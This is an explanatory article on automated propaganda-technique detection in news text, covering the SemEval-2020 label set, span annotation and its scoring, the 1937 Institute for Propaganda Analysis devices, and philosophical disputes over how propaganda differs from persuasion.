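# Automated detection of propaganda techniques in news text: the labels, the SemEval-2020 definitions and the dispute over what counts as propaganda

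## From judging news outlets to marking passages

Propaganda-technique detection is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A program takes a news article, marks the passages that use a rhetorical or psychological device from a fixed list, and names the device in each. Researchers call the devices techniques and the list a label set. Typical techniques are loaded language (words with a strong emotional charge), straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim) and appeal to fear. Most research on automated propaganda detection in news has taken this form since 2019, when a group centred on the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) published a corpus of news articles with such passages marked by hand.

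In January 2018 the website Personal Liberty ran an article under the headline "Manchin says Democrats acted like babies at the SOTU". Joe Manchin was a Democratic senator for West Virginia, and the SOTU was President Trump's State of the Union speech. QCRI later used the article as the worked example for a competition. For the headline, a correct detector returns one line:

```
123456   Name_Calling,Labeling   34   40
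```

The first number identifies the article. The technique comes next, followed by the positions where the passage starts and ends. Characters are counted from 0 and the end position is just past the passage, so 34 to 40 marks the six letters of "babies". A passage marked this way is called a span. The article's opening lines contain four more spans. "Stupid and petty" is labeled loaded language. A remark that the party cares more about obstruction than progress is labeled a black-and-white fallacy, the presentation of two options as if there were no others. "Not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" is labeled exaggeration. Spans may overlap, so "killed his grandma" is also labeled separately as loaded language. The format has no field for who is speaking, whether the claim is true, or what the writer hoped to achieve.

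### Gold labels, training and scores

A detector of this kind learns from examples that people have marked. Annotators read articles and mark spans according to written guidelines, and both the marking and the resulting marks are called annotation. In the QCRI project, two annotators marked each article separately, then met a senior colleague, the consolidator, to settle their differences. The label they agreed on, called the gold label, counts as the correct answer in training and scoring, however much the annotators disagreed at first.

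The researchers then divide the articles into three sets. On the training set, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output comes close to the gold labels. The researchers use a smaller development set to choose between versions of the program. They withhold the test set until the end, because a program can do well on articles it has already seen by memorizing them. A program that sorts items into categories is called a classifier, and the classifiers of 2019 and 2020 learned only from text and labels. Anything such a classifier learns about straw men comes from the passages with that label, not from the definition the annotators used.

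Two numbers describe how well it does. Precision is the share of its marks that are right, and recall is the share of the gold marks that it finds. Either is easy to push up at the expense of the other. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, report the scores of a "system" that does no reading whatever and declares every sentence propagandistic. Their test set had 4,265 sentences, of which roughly 1,020 contained at least one technique according to the gold labels. Flagging everything finds all of them, so recall is 100%. Precision is only 23.92%. The usual summary figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

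F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 23.92 × 100 / 123.92 = 38.61

An ordinary average of precision and recall would have given about 62, which is too high for a useless system. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, but it still gives this system 38.61. An F1 in the high thirties on this task is therefore no evidence of skill, and the 60.98 of the best trained system in the same paper should be compared with 38.61 rather than with zero.

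### The seven devices of 1937

The habit of listing techniques is much older than the software. In 1937 Clyde R. Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, set up the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with money from the department-store owner Edward Filene. The Institute published a bulletin for teachers, newspapers and the general public. Its second issue, in November 1937, carried an unsigned article on seven "propaganda devices", and Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, shows from the Institute's records that Miller wrote it, mostly out of his own lecture material. The devices in the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) are these:

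- Name calling: giving a person, group or idea a bad name, such as "heretic" or "red", so that people condemn it without looking at the evidence.
- Glittering generalities: the same trick with good names. The propagandist ties a programme to "virtue words" like freedom, honour or the American way.
- Transfer: borrowing the prestige of something people revere, as when a cartoonist has Uncle Sam frown at a budget for unemployment relief.
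- Testimonial: using somebody's endorsement, for a cigarette or for a national policy.
- Plain folks: winning trust by seeming ordinary. Candidates pitch hay and eat apple pie for the newspapermen.
- Card stacking: arranging the facts against the truth, by omission, false emphasis, distortion or plain lying.
- Band wagon: urging people to follow the crowd because everybody is doing it.

Miller held that the devices work by appealing to emotion where reason ought to decide. He did not say that emotion was bad, or that everyone who used the devices had bad aims. According to Sproule, the Institute repeatedly told readers that after spotting a device, they still had to judge separately whether the propaganda served a useful or a harmful purpose.

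Within a few years of the list's publication, an estimated one million American schoolchildren were using the Institute's method, and pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". The Institute also gave each device an icon: an old shoe for plain folks, an ace of spades for card stacking, a bandmaster's hat and baton for band wagon. The icons showed readers where in a speech each device was used, as span annotation would eighty years later with character positions instead of printed symbols. The journal *ETC* reprinted the set in 1995 in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*.

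It also drew objections that are relevant to the later software. The seven categories overlapped, so they were of little use to social scientists who wanted to count things in texts. The Institute also applied its method to all sides. When it pointed out self-serving language in British statements as well as German ones, the columnist Max Lerner complained that it was turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" and that such general suspicion helped Hitler. The Institute closed in January 1942. Historians have recently returned to it, and *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) compares the interwar study of propaganda with today's research on disinformation.

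### Labelling articles by their outlet

When computer scientists began studying propaganda in the 2010s, they labelled whole news outlets rather than the devices used in the text. Training a classifier requires thousands of labelled articles, and paying people to read that many is expensive. With outlet labelling, somebody judges each outlet once, and every article takes the label of the outlet that published it. This is called distant supervision, because the label comes from a fact about the source and not from the text.

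In 2017 Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, in *Truth of Varying Shades*, sorted news into trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda. They described propaganda as writing that misleads readers into believing in a political or social agenda, a definition that depends on the writer's intent. Their labels came from a list of unreliable websites in *US News & World Report*. Two sites, Natural News and Activist Report, supplied all of the more than 33,000 propaganda articles. With so few sources, it is hard to tell whether a classifier has learned to recognise propaganda or just the two websites. Their classifier's F1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.65 on outlets that were not in its training data.

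Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) described *Proppy*, a public website that grouped articles about the same event and ranked them by a "propaganda score", the estimated likelihood that an article contains devices meant to sway the reader. They adopted the Institute's definition of propaganda as expression deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. For training, they collected 51,294 articles from 104 outlets and used the verdicts of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news organisations, to class ten outlets as propagandistic and 94 as trustworthy. Ten propagandistic outlets are much better than the earlier two, but Freedom Outpost and Frontpage Magazine account for half of the 5,737 propagandistic articles.

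Personal Liberty is one of the ten. Under outlet labelling, the Manchin article counts as propaganda because it appeared there, and so does everything else on the site, regardless of content.

### The move to passages

Three of Proppy's four authors were among those who argued against this method later the same year. Da San Martino and colleagues pointed out that propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective pieces to gain credibility, and that respected outlets occasionally publish articles that push an agenda. Outlet labels are wrong for both kinds of article. The researchers granted that a system might still learn something useful from such labels, but objected to using them for testing, because a score measured against wrong answers cannot be fair. They also wanted systems that could give reasons. Readers who are told only that an article scores high for propaganda have to take it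 on trust, but they can disagree with a specific judgement, such as marking the word "babies" as name calling.

In preliminary trials, the researchers found that average annotators could not set their own views aside and were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with it. So they hired six professionals from an annotation company, A Data Pro, to look for eighteen specific techniques. The professionals marked 7,485 spans in 451 articles, and an extended version of this dataset became known as the Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC).

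The researchers again used Media Bias/Fact Check to choose the outlets, and 372 of the 451 articles (82.5%) came from thirteen that it rated as propagandistic. Outlet ratings no longer determined the labels, but they still affected which articles the annotators saw and a classifier would learn from.

The work then turned into a series of shared tasks, public competitions in which organisers give every team the same training articles, withhold the gold labels of the test set and rank the results. The series began with the Hack the News Datathon of 21 to 27 January 2019, which according to QCRI drew more than 250 participants from over 50 countries. The datathon still used both methods. Workshop notes by Algolit (2019), a group that discussed the datathon while it was running, list one task with about 60,000 whole articles labelled by source and two tasks on some 450 articles annotated by hand.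 The announcement, *Hack The News Global Datathon* (Nakov, 2019), still listed identifying propagandistic news sources among the aims.

By the autumn the article-level task had been dropped. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, describe a two-part competition at a workshop in Hong Kong. In one part, systems had to find each span of text that used a propaganda technique and name the technique. In the other, they only had to detect whether a sentence contained any technique. Ninety teams registered and 39 submitted predictions.

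Finding propaganda techniques and naming them at the same time proved very hard, and the best system reached an F1 of just under 25. The organisers therefore split the task in two for the next round, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), part of a long-running series of competitions in language processing. It used an enlarged corpus of 536 articles. In span identification, a system receives an article and returns the passages that use any technique, without naming it. In technique classification, it receives a passage that annotators have already marked and picks one of fourteen labels, down from eighteen. Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results on the test set. The split made the problem easier to study, but a system in the second subtask never has to decide whether a passage uses a technique at all, which a reader of ordinary news would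 need it to do first.

The change is easiest to see in the Manchin article, which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had also marked, by hand, with Miller's seven devices. They labelled "babies", "stupid", "petty" and "killed his grandma" as name calling. They labelled a sentence praising Manchin for standing when Trump came in, while his colleagues declined to, as card stacking, because pictures from the evening showed other Democrats on their feet. Of the passages marked in those opening lines, only this one was marked for giving readers a false belief. In the competition version, the gold label for that sentence is "non-propaganda". The new list leaves out card stacking because it includes only techniques that an annotator can judge from the article itself, and nobody can tell from the article who else stood up.

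The organisers worked from the wording because, as Da San Martino and colleagues wrote of the 2019 competition, "proving intent is not easy", whereas anyone can examine an article's language for techniques. Yet the Institute's definition depends on intent, and the SemEval organisers ended with a warning that "not everything that appears to be propaganda actually is". A program that marks "babies" may have found propaganda, an insult, a habit of the annotators, or the house style of the thirteen websites that supplied most of the articles.

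## Where scholars draw the line between persuasion and propaganda

The SemEval organisers warned that some texts only look like propaganda, and so conceded that propaganda is more than the techniques on their list. Their working assumption, taken from Miller, was that propaganda can be recognised by faulty reasoning or appeals to emotion. This suits automated detection because both can be found in the wording. Several philosophers and communication scholars think the assumption is mistaken, pointing to propaganda that is true and reasonably argued, and to bad arguments that nobody would call propaganda. They do not agree on what should replace it.

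The word "propaganda" was originally neutral. It comes from the name of a Vatican office that Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith, and in Spanish, *propaganda electoral* still means ordinary election advertising. The English word took on a negative sense in the twentieth century. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a philosophy paper that defends this negative sense, cites a program that measures which words appear in similar contexts. In a collection of school and first-year college reading, the closest words to "propaganda" were "nazi", "nazis" and "hitler". The list also includes "alliance", "berlin" and "1945", which weakens this evidence, since students may simply meet the word in chapters on the world wars.

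### Neutral definitions

Some well-known definitions of propaganda are neutral. In 1946 Bruce Lannes Smith and the political scientist Harold Lasswell called it "one means by which large numbers of people are induced to act together", the first definition listed in the Media Education Lab's *What is Propaganda?*. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, used the word for his own work. His book *Propaganda* (1928) applied it to any sustained effort to shape events so that the public would think differently of a company, an idea or a group. Smith and Lasswell define propaganda by its scale and Bernays by sustained effort, and a reader could not see either in a single passage.

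Miller's Institute for Propaganda Analysis made the fullest case for a neutral definition in *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939). It described a propagandist as someone who tries to "put something across", good or bad, and seldom welcomes scrutiny, whereas a scientist has nothing to put across and wants criticism. The Institute argued that the seven devices do not separate good propagandists from bad ones, or even propagandists from other people, since we all use them in our daily dealings with each other. It considered a testimonial fair if it adds emphasis to an accurate idea. It asked readers to judge purpose separately, and offered the standard that propaganda is compatible with democracy when it tends to preserve and extend it.

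The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross (2002), in *Understanding Propaganda*, objects that the Institute's definition covers a parent telling a child to go to bed. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* adds that the definition also covers a scientist trying to convince her colleagues. Both papers argue that the Institute treated propaganda as a danger but omitted what makes it dangerous from the definition.

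The Institute's partial answer was that people tend to defend propaganda that fits their own opinions and attack the rest. If a bad purpose were part of the definition, readers could exempt their own side before examining anything. That is a good reason to keep the word neutral in a classroom, but the definition still covers nearly every newspaper editorial. A reader can often tell from one passage that the writer wants to influence people, but not whether the writer settled on the conclusion beforehand and would have kept it regardless of the evidence.

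### Planning, and propaganda that nobody planned

Organisation matters more to the communication scholars Jowett and O'Donnell, in *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*. They define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt" to shape perceptions, manipulate thinking and direct behaviour so that people respond as the propagandist wants. "Deliberate" means that somebody planned the message in advance. "Systematic" means that the work goes on with organised regularity, often in a department set up for it. Falsehood is not required. During the Second World War the director John Ford filmed the actual battle of Midway for the US Navy and cut in scenes of an American family at home. Jowett and O'Donnell class the film as "white" propaganda: its source was known and nothing in it was false or deceitful, but Ford designed it to strengthen support for the war. (Ford himself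 forbade his editor to use the word.)

On their account, persuasion is interactive and tries to satisfy the needs of both sides, whereas propaganda serves the propagandist. Ford's film shows how hard this distinction is to apply, because an American who wanted to win the war could fairly have said that the film met his needs as well as the navy's. A paragraph of news doesn't contain enough information to show whether it serves its audience's needs or belongs to a systematic campaign. The first judgment requires a good deal of knowledge about the audience, and the second requires the campaign's plans, its budget or at least a long run of its output.

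Another objection is that propaganda may not require intent. The philosopher Megan Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, draws this point from Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's study of the American press. They found that mainstream outlets gave more coverage, and more sympathetic coverage, to the victims of America's adversaries than to the victims of the United States and its client states. They attributed this slant to newsrooms' need to attract advertisers and stay on good terms with official sources, rather than to orders from above. A definition that requires intent would exclude such coverage. Dropping the requirement altogether would include messages that have a propagandistic effect by accident, so Hyska requires that a message either produce its effect other than by accident or have been apt to produce it.

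The French sociologist Jacques Ellul defined propaganda very broadly in his 1962 book *Propaganda*. He saw it as a feature of technological societies, with much the same results under communists, Nazis and Western democracies. He thought it could stir people to revolt or war, but could also lead them to take their society's way of life for granted and behave accordingly. *Defining Propaganda*, a chapter on Ellul's sociology, describes the same two outcomes, mass action and integration, and includes private bodies as well as states among those that pursue them. Integration is slow, and no one is obviously to blame for it. Schools and films contribute to it, often through people who don't realize they are doing so.

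Ellul also denied that propaganda and facts are opposites. He thought modern audiences demanded facts and that propagandists did best to supply accurate ones. One of his examples of rational propaganda was a car advertisement full of correct technical figures. The reader soon forgets the figures but keeps the impression they made. He considered the resulting behavior irrational, as people came to cling to a course of action without thinking about it any more. If he was right, propaganda can be effective even when every sentence in it would pass a fact-check.

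Jowett and O'Donnell find the breadth of Ellul's definition "troublesome" because he counted nearly every biased message in society as propaganda, and analysts have to be able to identify propaganda to study it. The complaint is fair for detection, but it does not show that he was wrong about how societies work. For Ellul, the deciding feature is an effect that builds up over years through many messages, so there may be no particular passage for an annotator to mark.

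### Defects in the message

Ross wanted a definition that explains why "propaganda" is a criticism. She sets four conditions: the message must be epistemically defective, meaning roughly that it is a bad guide to what is true or right; somebody must use it with the intention to persuade; the audience must be a socially significant group of people; and the sender must act on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. The last two conditions exclude a parent persuading a child at bedtime.

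Ross's first condition, that the message be defective, does most to separate propaganda from persuasion. She chose it after rejecting two simpler conditions. She rejected lying because true believers spread propaganda sincerely and careful propagandists avoid falsehoods that people might catch. She rejected emotional appeal, citing Bertrand Russell's 1922 remark that the line between emotion and reason is less sharp than people suppose and that a clever man can build a clever argument for almost any position. On her account, a message is defective if it is false, inappropriate, or connected with the audience's other beliefs in an inapt, misleading or unwarranted way. This definition also covers commands and metaphors, which are neither true nor false.

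Ross's best example is a television advertisement from the 1990 campaign of Jesse Helms, a Republican senator for North Carolina, against Harvey Gantt, who is Black. White hands crumple a rejection letter while a voice tells viewers that they needed the job and deserved it most, but that a racial quota obliged the employer to hire someone from a minority. According to Ross, nothing in the advertisement is false. It misleads by making viewers think that Gantt supported racial quotas, when he had publicly opposed them.

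A viewer who had only the ad could not have found the defect, because the advertisement does not state Gantt's actual position. Some of the defects Ross has in mind, such as an invalid argument or a grotesque metaphor, can be seen in the work itself. Finding others requires knowing the facts and what the audience already believes. Critics have called her condition vague. Ross replies that it gives people something definite to argue about, because anyone who calls a work propaganda must say how it misleads, and someone else may then offer a better reading.

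The definition has another weakness, which *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* tries to repair. A school that teaches Newton's physics on a ministry's instructions passes on a theory that is strictly false, but this is surely not propaganda. The paper therefore adds that the persuasion must serve direct political ends. It also requires that the sender knew of the defect or should have known. Under this condition, a politician who studies the best climate science of 2022 and repeats its conclusions in a speech has not produced propaganda, even if new research in 2087 proves the science partly wrong. A sincere Nazi's persuasion still counts, because he should have known better. These repairs are sensible, but each one ties the definition more closely to facts about the sender, which the SemEval organisers had hoped to avoid considering.

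The philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *Propaganda Defined*, a chapter of his book *How Propaganda Works* (2015), that propaganda need not be false or insincere. A politician who tells an American crowd "There are Muslims among us" is using a true statement to spread fear. Hitler believed what he said about the Jews and also used it for calculated effect.

Stanley sets these requirements aside and looks at how a message relates to the ideal it appeals to. Supporting propaganda presents itself as embodying an ideal and helps to realise it, but by emotional or other nonrational means. His examples include waving the flag to strengthen patriotism and printing "cigarettes kill" on a packet. Undermining propaganda appeals to an ideal to promote something that erodes it. His example is the American campaign for strict voter identification laws, whose supporters invoked fair elections. A news organisation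 found ten cases of voter impersonation in twelve years of records, in a country with 146 million registered voters. In Pennsylvania alone, 758,000 voters lacked the proper identification. According to Stanley, people miss the contradiction because they, and possibly the speaker too, hold a flawed ideology, a set of beliefs that stops them from weighing the evidence properly.

To recognise undermining propaganda, one therefore has to know what a proposal would do as well as how its supporters talk about it. Stanley accepts that it will often be unclear at the time whether a contribution to public debate is propaganda, and that accusations of propaganda will always be political. He says emotion is often rational and responds to reasons, but becomes a problem when it far exceeds the evidence for it. An annotator who marks a sentence as frightening has not established whether the fear is excessive.

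*Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017), a review of Stanley's book, accepts that propaganda can be true and need not mislead, but finds that his definitions contradict one another and that his theory is both too broad and too narrow. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* questions the value of a concept that groups legitimate protest and public information with Nazi newspapers. One answer is that they can work in the same way. An honest health ministry and a dishonest party may both frighten people so much that they stop deliberating, and it is useful to have a word for what they have in common. It is less clear that the word should be "propaganda", given its associations.

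### Is propaganda always a way around reason?

In *Media Argumentation*, the logician Douglas Walton describes propaganda as one-sided advocacy that aims at action and is indifferent to logic. The propagandist uses whichever argument works best, sound or unsound. Walton does not think this makes propaganda wrong in itself, because listeners who know they are hearing an advocate can allow for it. He thinks it becomes wrong when the propagandist presents advocacy as something else, such as a balanced discussion or a neutral news report. On this view, a paragraph that is innocent in a party leaflet could be objectionable on a newspaper's front page.

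Calling an argument propaganda therefore does not refute it. In *Riflessioni attorno alle tipologie argomentative veicolate dai media*, an essay from an Italian media-monitoring institute, Canseco (2020) notes that people often make the mistake of dismissing an argument as irrational or fallacious as soon as they class it as propaganda. Canseco finds this habit especially evident in logic and critical-thinking textbooks.

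In *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, Hyska (2021) most directly challenges the idea that propaganda is whatever incites individuals to form beliefs irrationally. For that definition to work, irrational influence would have to be both necessary and sufficient for propaganda.

She argues that triggering biases in people's thinking is not sufficient to make something propaganda, because a huge range of things do this and most have nothing to do with propaganda. Shop prices that end in 99 would be an everyday example.

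Hyska also questions whether propaganda must persuade by irrational means. She imagines a workplace where the staff are trying to form a union. Management hands out pamphlets about similar workplaces that outsourced the work after a union drive, so the organisers lost their jobs. The stories are true, and so is the conclusion they encourage, that organising will be difficult and risky. The pamphlets look like propaganda, even though it is rational to consider such evidence before joining.

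Someone who sides with Ross could answer that the message is defective because the pamphlets leave out the union drives that succeeded. This answer works if the missing cases would change what the evidence supports. But Hyska stipulates that the conclusion is true, and if the full record would support it equally well, it is hard to say what the staff have been misled about. Real pamphlets are seldom this accurate, but the example does show that a propagandist can get the desired result from good evidence when the facts happen to be favourable.

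Examples from Syria and China support Hyska's case. The political scientist Haifeng Huang uses the term "hard propaganda" for messages so crude that citizens see through them. Syrian state media called Hafiz al-Assad the country's "premier pharmacist", and according to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed it, including the officials who arranged the praise. Huang argues that Chinese viewers likewise dislike and ridicule the state news programme *Xinwen Lianbo*, but that the government shows them its strength by putting the programme on the nation's screens every evening at seven. He found that students who knew the government's messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to believe that it could keep order and less willing to express dissent. Hyska points out that this belief rests on good evidence, because a state that can fill the airwaves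 with absurdities probably is powerful, and keeping quiet may be prudent.

The second kind is propaganda by the deed, which nineteenth-century anarchists contrasted with pamphlets and speeches. The term now suggests bombings, but Hyska uses a milder example from the anarchist Paul Brousse. In 1877 police in Berne attacked demonstrators for carrying a red flag. The demonstration gave evidence to Swiss workers who believed they had every possible freedom, and they reasonably concluded that they did not.

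These examples are a bigger problem for some rival accounts than for others. Ross looks for a defect in the message. The claim about the premier pharmacist is plainly false, so it meets her first condition even though nobody has reasoned badly. The flag in Berne is a harder case for her because nothing about it was misleading.

A defender of the older view can also say that "propaganda" has several meanings, and that theorists may keep the word for the irrational kind. Hyska replies that such a concept would be of little use in political theory, because people become irrational for many reasons unrelated to politics, and a concept of propaganda ought to pick out something political. In the 2021 chapter, she proposes that propaganda creates or destroys group agency, the capacity of people to act together. The pamphlets and the evening news discourage groups from forming, while Brousse's demonstrators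 hoped to inspire one. She expects the objection that anybody who wants to influence a group must first change its members' beliefs. She agrees, but says those beliefs share only their bearing on what the group can do. Some are true, some are false, and people reach some of them by weighing evidence.

Her reply to the defender is persuasive for political theory, but less so for someone building a warning tool for newspaper readers, who may care more about manipulation than about whether the result is a trade union. *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion* (Godber and Origgi, 2023) is closer to what such a person needs because it distinguishes propaganda from legitimate persuasion by the rhetorical strategies each uses, which can be visible in a text, unlike effects on groups.

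### Four cases

Applying the definitions to the same four cases shows how they differ in practice. The first is a wartime poster telling young men that their country needs them, and the second is the words "cigarettes kill" on a packet. The third is a news report of the sort Walton described in 1997, in which a national news service covers a battle where its own side lost few soldiers and omits another where it lost many. Everything in the report is true. The fourth is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech at the March on Washington in August 1963. Stanley discusses cigarette warnings himself, but most of the other verdicts come from applying each definition's wording, and some are open to argument.

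| Account | Recruitment poster | "Cigarettes kill" | One-sided war report | "I Have a Dream" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Propaganda Analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the omission is deliberate | Yes |
| Jowett and O'Donnell | Yes | Persuasion, if it serves smokers' needs too | Yes, if it belongs to a planned effort | Persuasion, if it serves the listeners' needs too |
| Ellul | Yes, as part of the war effort | Yes, if the campaign is sustained | Yes; accuracy makes no difference | As part of the movement's work, hardly alone |
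| Ross | Only if it misleads | No | Yes, because of what it omits | Only if a claim or metaphor misleads |
| Stanley | Yes, supporting | Yes, supporting, and acceptable | The outlet is a "vehicle of propaganda" if it does this regularly | Yes, supporting, if feeling does the work of reasons |
| Hyska | Possibly: it recruits people into a group | No, if it only changes private habits | Possibly, if it affects support for the war | Possibly: it builds a movement |

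Hyska says only "possibly" because she offers the effect on group agency as a necessary condition and does not claim that it is sufficient. Stanley finds the cigarette warning acceptable in a democracy only because citizens have tacitly allowed a health ministry to alarm them about subjects they have no time to research.

Scholars come closest to agreeing on the war report, which a search for techniques is least likely to catch. Its wording may be entirely neutral, and a reader would have to know about the other battle to notice the omission. Card stacking, the old device that fits the case, is not on the SemEval list. Stanley adds to the difficulty by holding that an outlet which claims to report all the relevant news but regularly withholds some of it is a vehicle of propaganda, even if it never publishes a propagandistic sentence. A correct set of spans for such an outlet would be empty.

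Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech uses many persuasive devices, but there is little agreement on whether it is propaganda. The paper describing SemEval-2020 Task 11 uses it to illustrate repetition. European annotation guidelines from 2023 quote it as an example of appeal to time, the argument that the moment to act has come. Both labels are correct, since King repeated "I have a dream" and told his listeners that now was the time.

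On Ross's account, neither observation settles whether the speech is propaganda. King intended to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political cause, so the only remaining question is whether his message was defective. Repeating a sentence does not make it less true. The urgency was justified if Black Americans had waited too long for their rights, and deciding that requires looking at the history rather than the phrasing. King also compared the promises of the Declaration of Independence to a cheque that America had failed to honour. To call the speech propaganda in Ross's sense, a critic would have to show that this comparison, or something else in the speech, is misleading.

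Stanley's wider concept makes it easier to include King, and elsewhere in *How Propaganda Works* Stanley calls the 1965 march at Selma a paradigm of democratically acceptable propaganda. He argues that King insisted on nonviolence while knowing that the marchers would meet extreme violence and that the media would show it to the country. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* replies that the march fits neither of Stanley's types. It argues that King was neither eroding the ideal of nonviolence nor bypassing anyone's reason, since it is rational to feel for people whom the police are beating. The reply seems right about the viewers' sympathy, and it applies equally to much of what annotators would mark as an appeal to emotion. Stanley also cites King's 1954 sermon "Propagandizing Christianity", but the paper answers that King was using the word in its old missionary sense.

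The SemEval organisers quoted King because they needed a clear, well-known example of repetition, not to accuse him of anything. Still, they presented repetition as a propaganda technique. If the speech is propaganda, the word has the Institute's neutral meaning, and marking the passage gives no reason to distrust it. If the speech is not propaganda, the technique also occurs outside propaganda, and marking it does not show whether a text is propaganda. By 2023 the phrase in general use was "persuasion techniques", which fits King's speech in either case.

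## The eighteen techniques and how they became fourteen labels

Repetition, which the SemEval organisers illustrated with King's speech, is one of eighteen techniques that Da San Martino and colleagues gave their annotators in 2019. Miller had listed seven devices, Anthony Weston's student handbook *A Rulebook for Arguments* has at least 24, and Wikipedia's page on propaganda techniques had 69 in May 2019. The researchers thought the lists differed mainly because some authors leave techniques out and others define one technique so broadly that it includes related ones. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), which assembled 22 techniques for captioned images, cites a work whose only technique is the smear.

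### What the researchers kept

To be included, a technique had to appear in news articles, and an annotator had to be able to judge it "intrinsically", without retrieving supporting information from elsewhere. The second condition ruled out card stacking, because an annotator cannot tell from the article alone what its writer left out.

Of Miller's other six devices, name calling and bandwagon kept their names, and testimonial became a special case of appeal to authority. Glittering generalities, transfer and plain folks are missing from the list, and the researchers give no reason. The definition of name calling covers part of glittering generalities, since it includes flattering labels as well as insulting ones. *Definitions*, a longer web version of the project's guidelines, lists glittering generalities separately and adds smears. The meme researchers brought back transfer, but only for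 images.

The definitions come from an odd mix of sources. Name calling comes from Miller, and exaggeration from Jowett and O'Donnell. The cited source for slogans is a conference paper on translating advertising slogans, for thought-terminating clichés a master's thesis on brainwashing, and for obfuscation a master's thesis about a Steinbeck novel. Doubt, appeal to fear and causal oversimplification have no cited source. Unsurprisingly, the definitions don't share a common test. Some describe a form of words, others an error in reasoning, and a few an intention.

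The table paraphrases each definition and adds an example from the researchers' papers or guidelines. The counts are for the 2019 set of 451 articles, and the last column shows what happened to each technique in the 2020 competition.

| Technique | Definition | Example | Count, 2019 | Label in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications, good or bad, used to influence an audience | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" | 2,547 | Unchanged |
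| Name calling, labeling | Giving the target a label that the audience fears, hates, loves or praises | "Bush the Lesser" | 1,294 | Unchanged |
| Repetition | Repeating a message until the audience accepts it | An article on Louis Farrakhan in which "Satan" recurs | 767 | Unchanged |
| Exaggeration, minimization | Making something seem greater or smaller than it is | "We're going to have unbelievable intelligence" | 571 | Unchanged |
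| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of someone or something | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" | 562 | Unchanged |
| Appeal to fear/prejudice | Winning support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative | "we must stop those refugees as they are terrorists" | 367 | Unchanged |
| Flag-waving | Using strong feeling for a nation or group to promote an action or idea | "patriotism mean no questions" | 330 | Unchanged |
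| Causal oversimplification | Assuming one cause where there are several; includes scapegoating | Blaming the hurricane in New Orleans on immoral residents | 233 | Unchanged |
| Slogans | A brief, striking phrase, which may include stereotypes | "Make America great again!" | 172 | Unchanged |
| Appeal to authority | Treating a claim as true only because an authority, real or supposed, supports it | Citing Serena Williams on the quality of American foreign policy | 169 | Unchanged |
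| Black-and-white fallacy, dictatorship | Offering two options as if no others existed, or dictating a single one | "There is no alternative to war" | 134 | Unchanged |
| Thought-terminating cliché | A stock phrase that discourages further discussion | "it is what it is" | 95 | Unchanged |
| Whataboutism | Accusing an opponent of hypocrisy without answering the argument | Meeting criticism on human rights by bringing up American slavery | 76 | Joined with straw man and red herring |
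| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Condemning an idea because people the audience hates like it | "Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!" | 66 | Joined with bandwagon |
| Red herring | Bringing in irrelevant material to draw attention from the issue | Answering a point about deterrence with the grief of victims' families | 48 | Joined with whataboutism and straw man |
| Bandwagon | Urging people to do something because everyone else does | "90% of citizens support our initiative. You should." | 17 | Joined with reductio ad Hitlerum |
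| Obfuscation, intentional vagueness, confusion | Being unclear on purpose, so that readers supply their own meaning | "Listening to" theft victims slides from hearing them out to shooting the thief for them | 17 | Dropped |
| Straw man | Replacing an opponent's claim with a similar one and refuting that | An atheist's opponent claims that he thinks the universe created itself | 15 | Joined with whataboutism and red herring |

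Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of all annotations, while the four rarest techniques together make up 1.3%. The count for repetition is inflated because annotators marked the original as well as every repeat. The techniques also range in length from single words to whole arguments. Spans of loaded language average 24 characters, or about four words, while appeals to authority average 131 characters, which is longer than the average sentence in the corpus.

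### The flowchart

Annotators had a flowchart beside each article, with questions in diamonds and techniques in rounded boxes, so they did not have to memorize the eighteen definitions. Hovering over a box showed the technique's definition, and clicking it opened a page of examples. Each technique also had a keyboard shortcut, so pressing "l" marked the selected words as loaded language. The instructions were to select as little text as possible and to keep personal feelings out of the annotations.

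The first question separates logical fallacies from appeals to emotion, following Miller's phrase "faulty reasoning and/or emotional appeals". Chen and Dhingra (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning for Detecting Propaganda Techniques*, describe how an annotator first considers whether the argument is rational, then whether the passage uses emotional words, and continues until she reaches a technique. The phrase "stupid and petty" from the Manchin article contains no argument, so she turns to the emotional side, finds that the words are charged, and labels it loaded language. The remark that the Democrats care more about obstruction than progress contains flawed reasoning, so she should label it a black-and-white fallacy.

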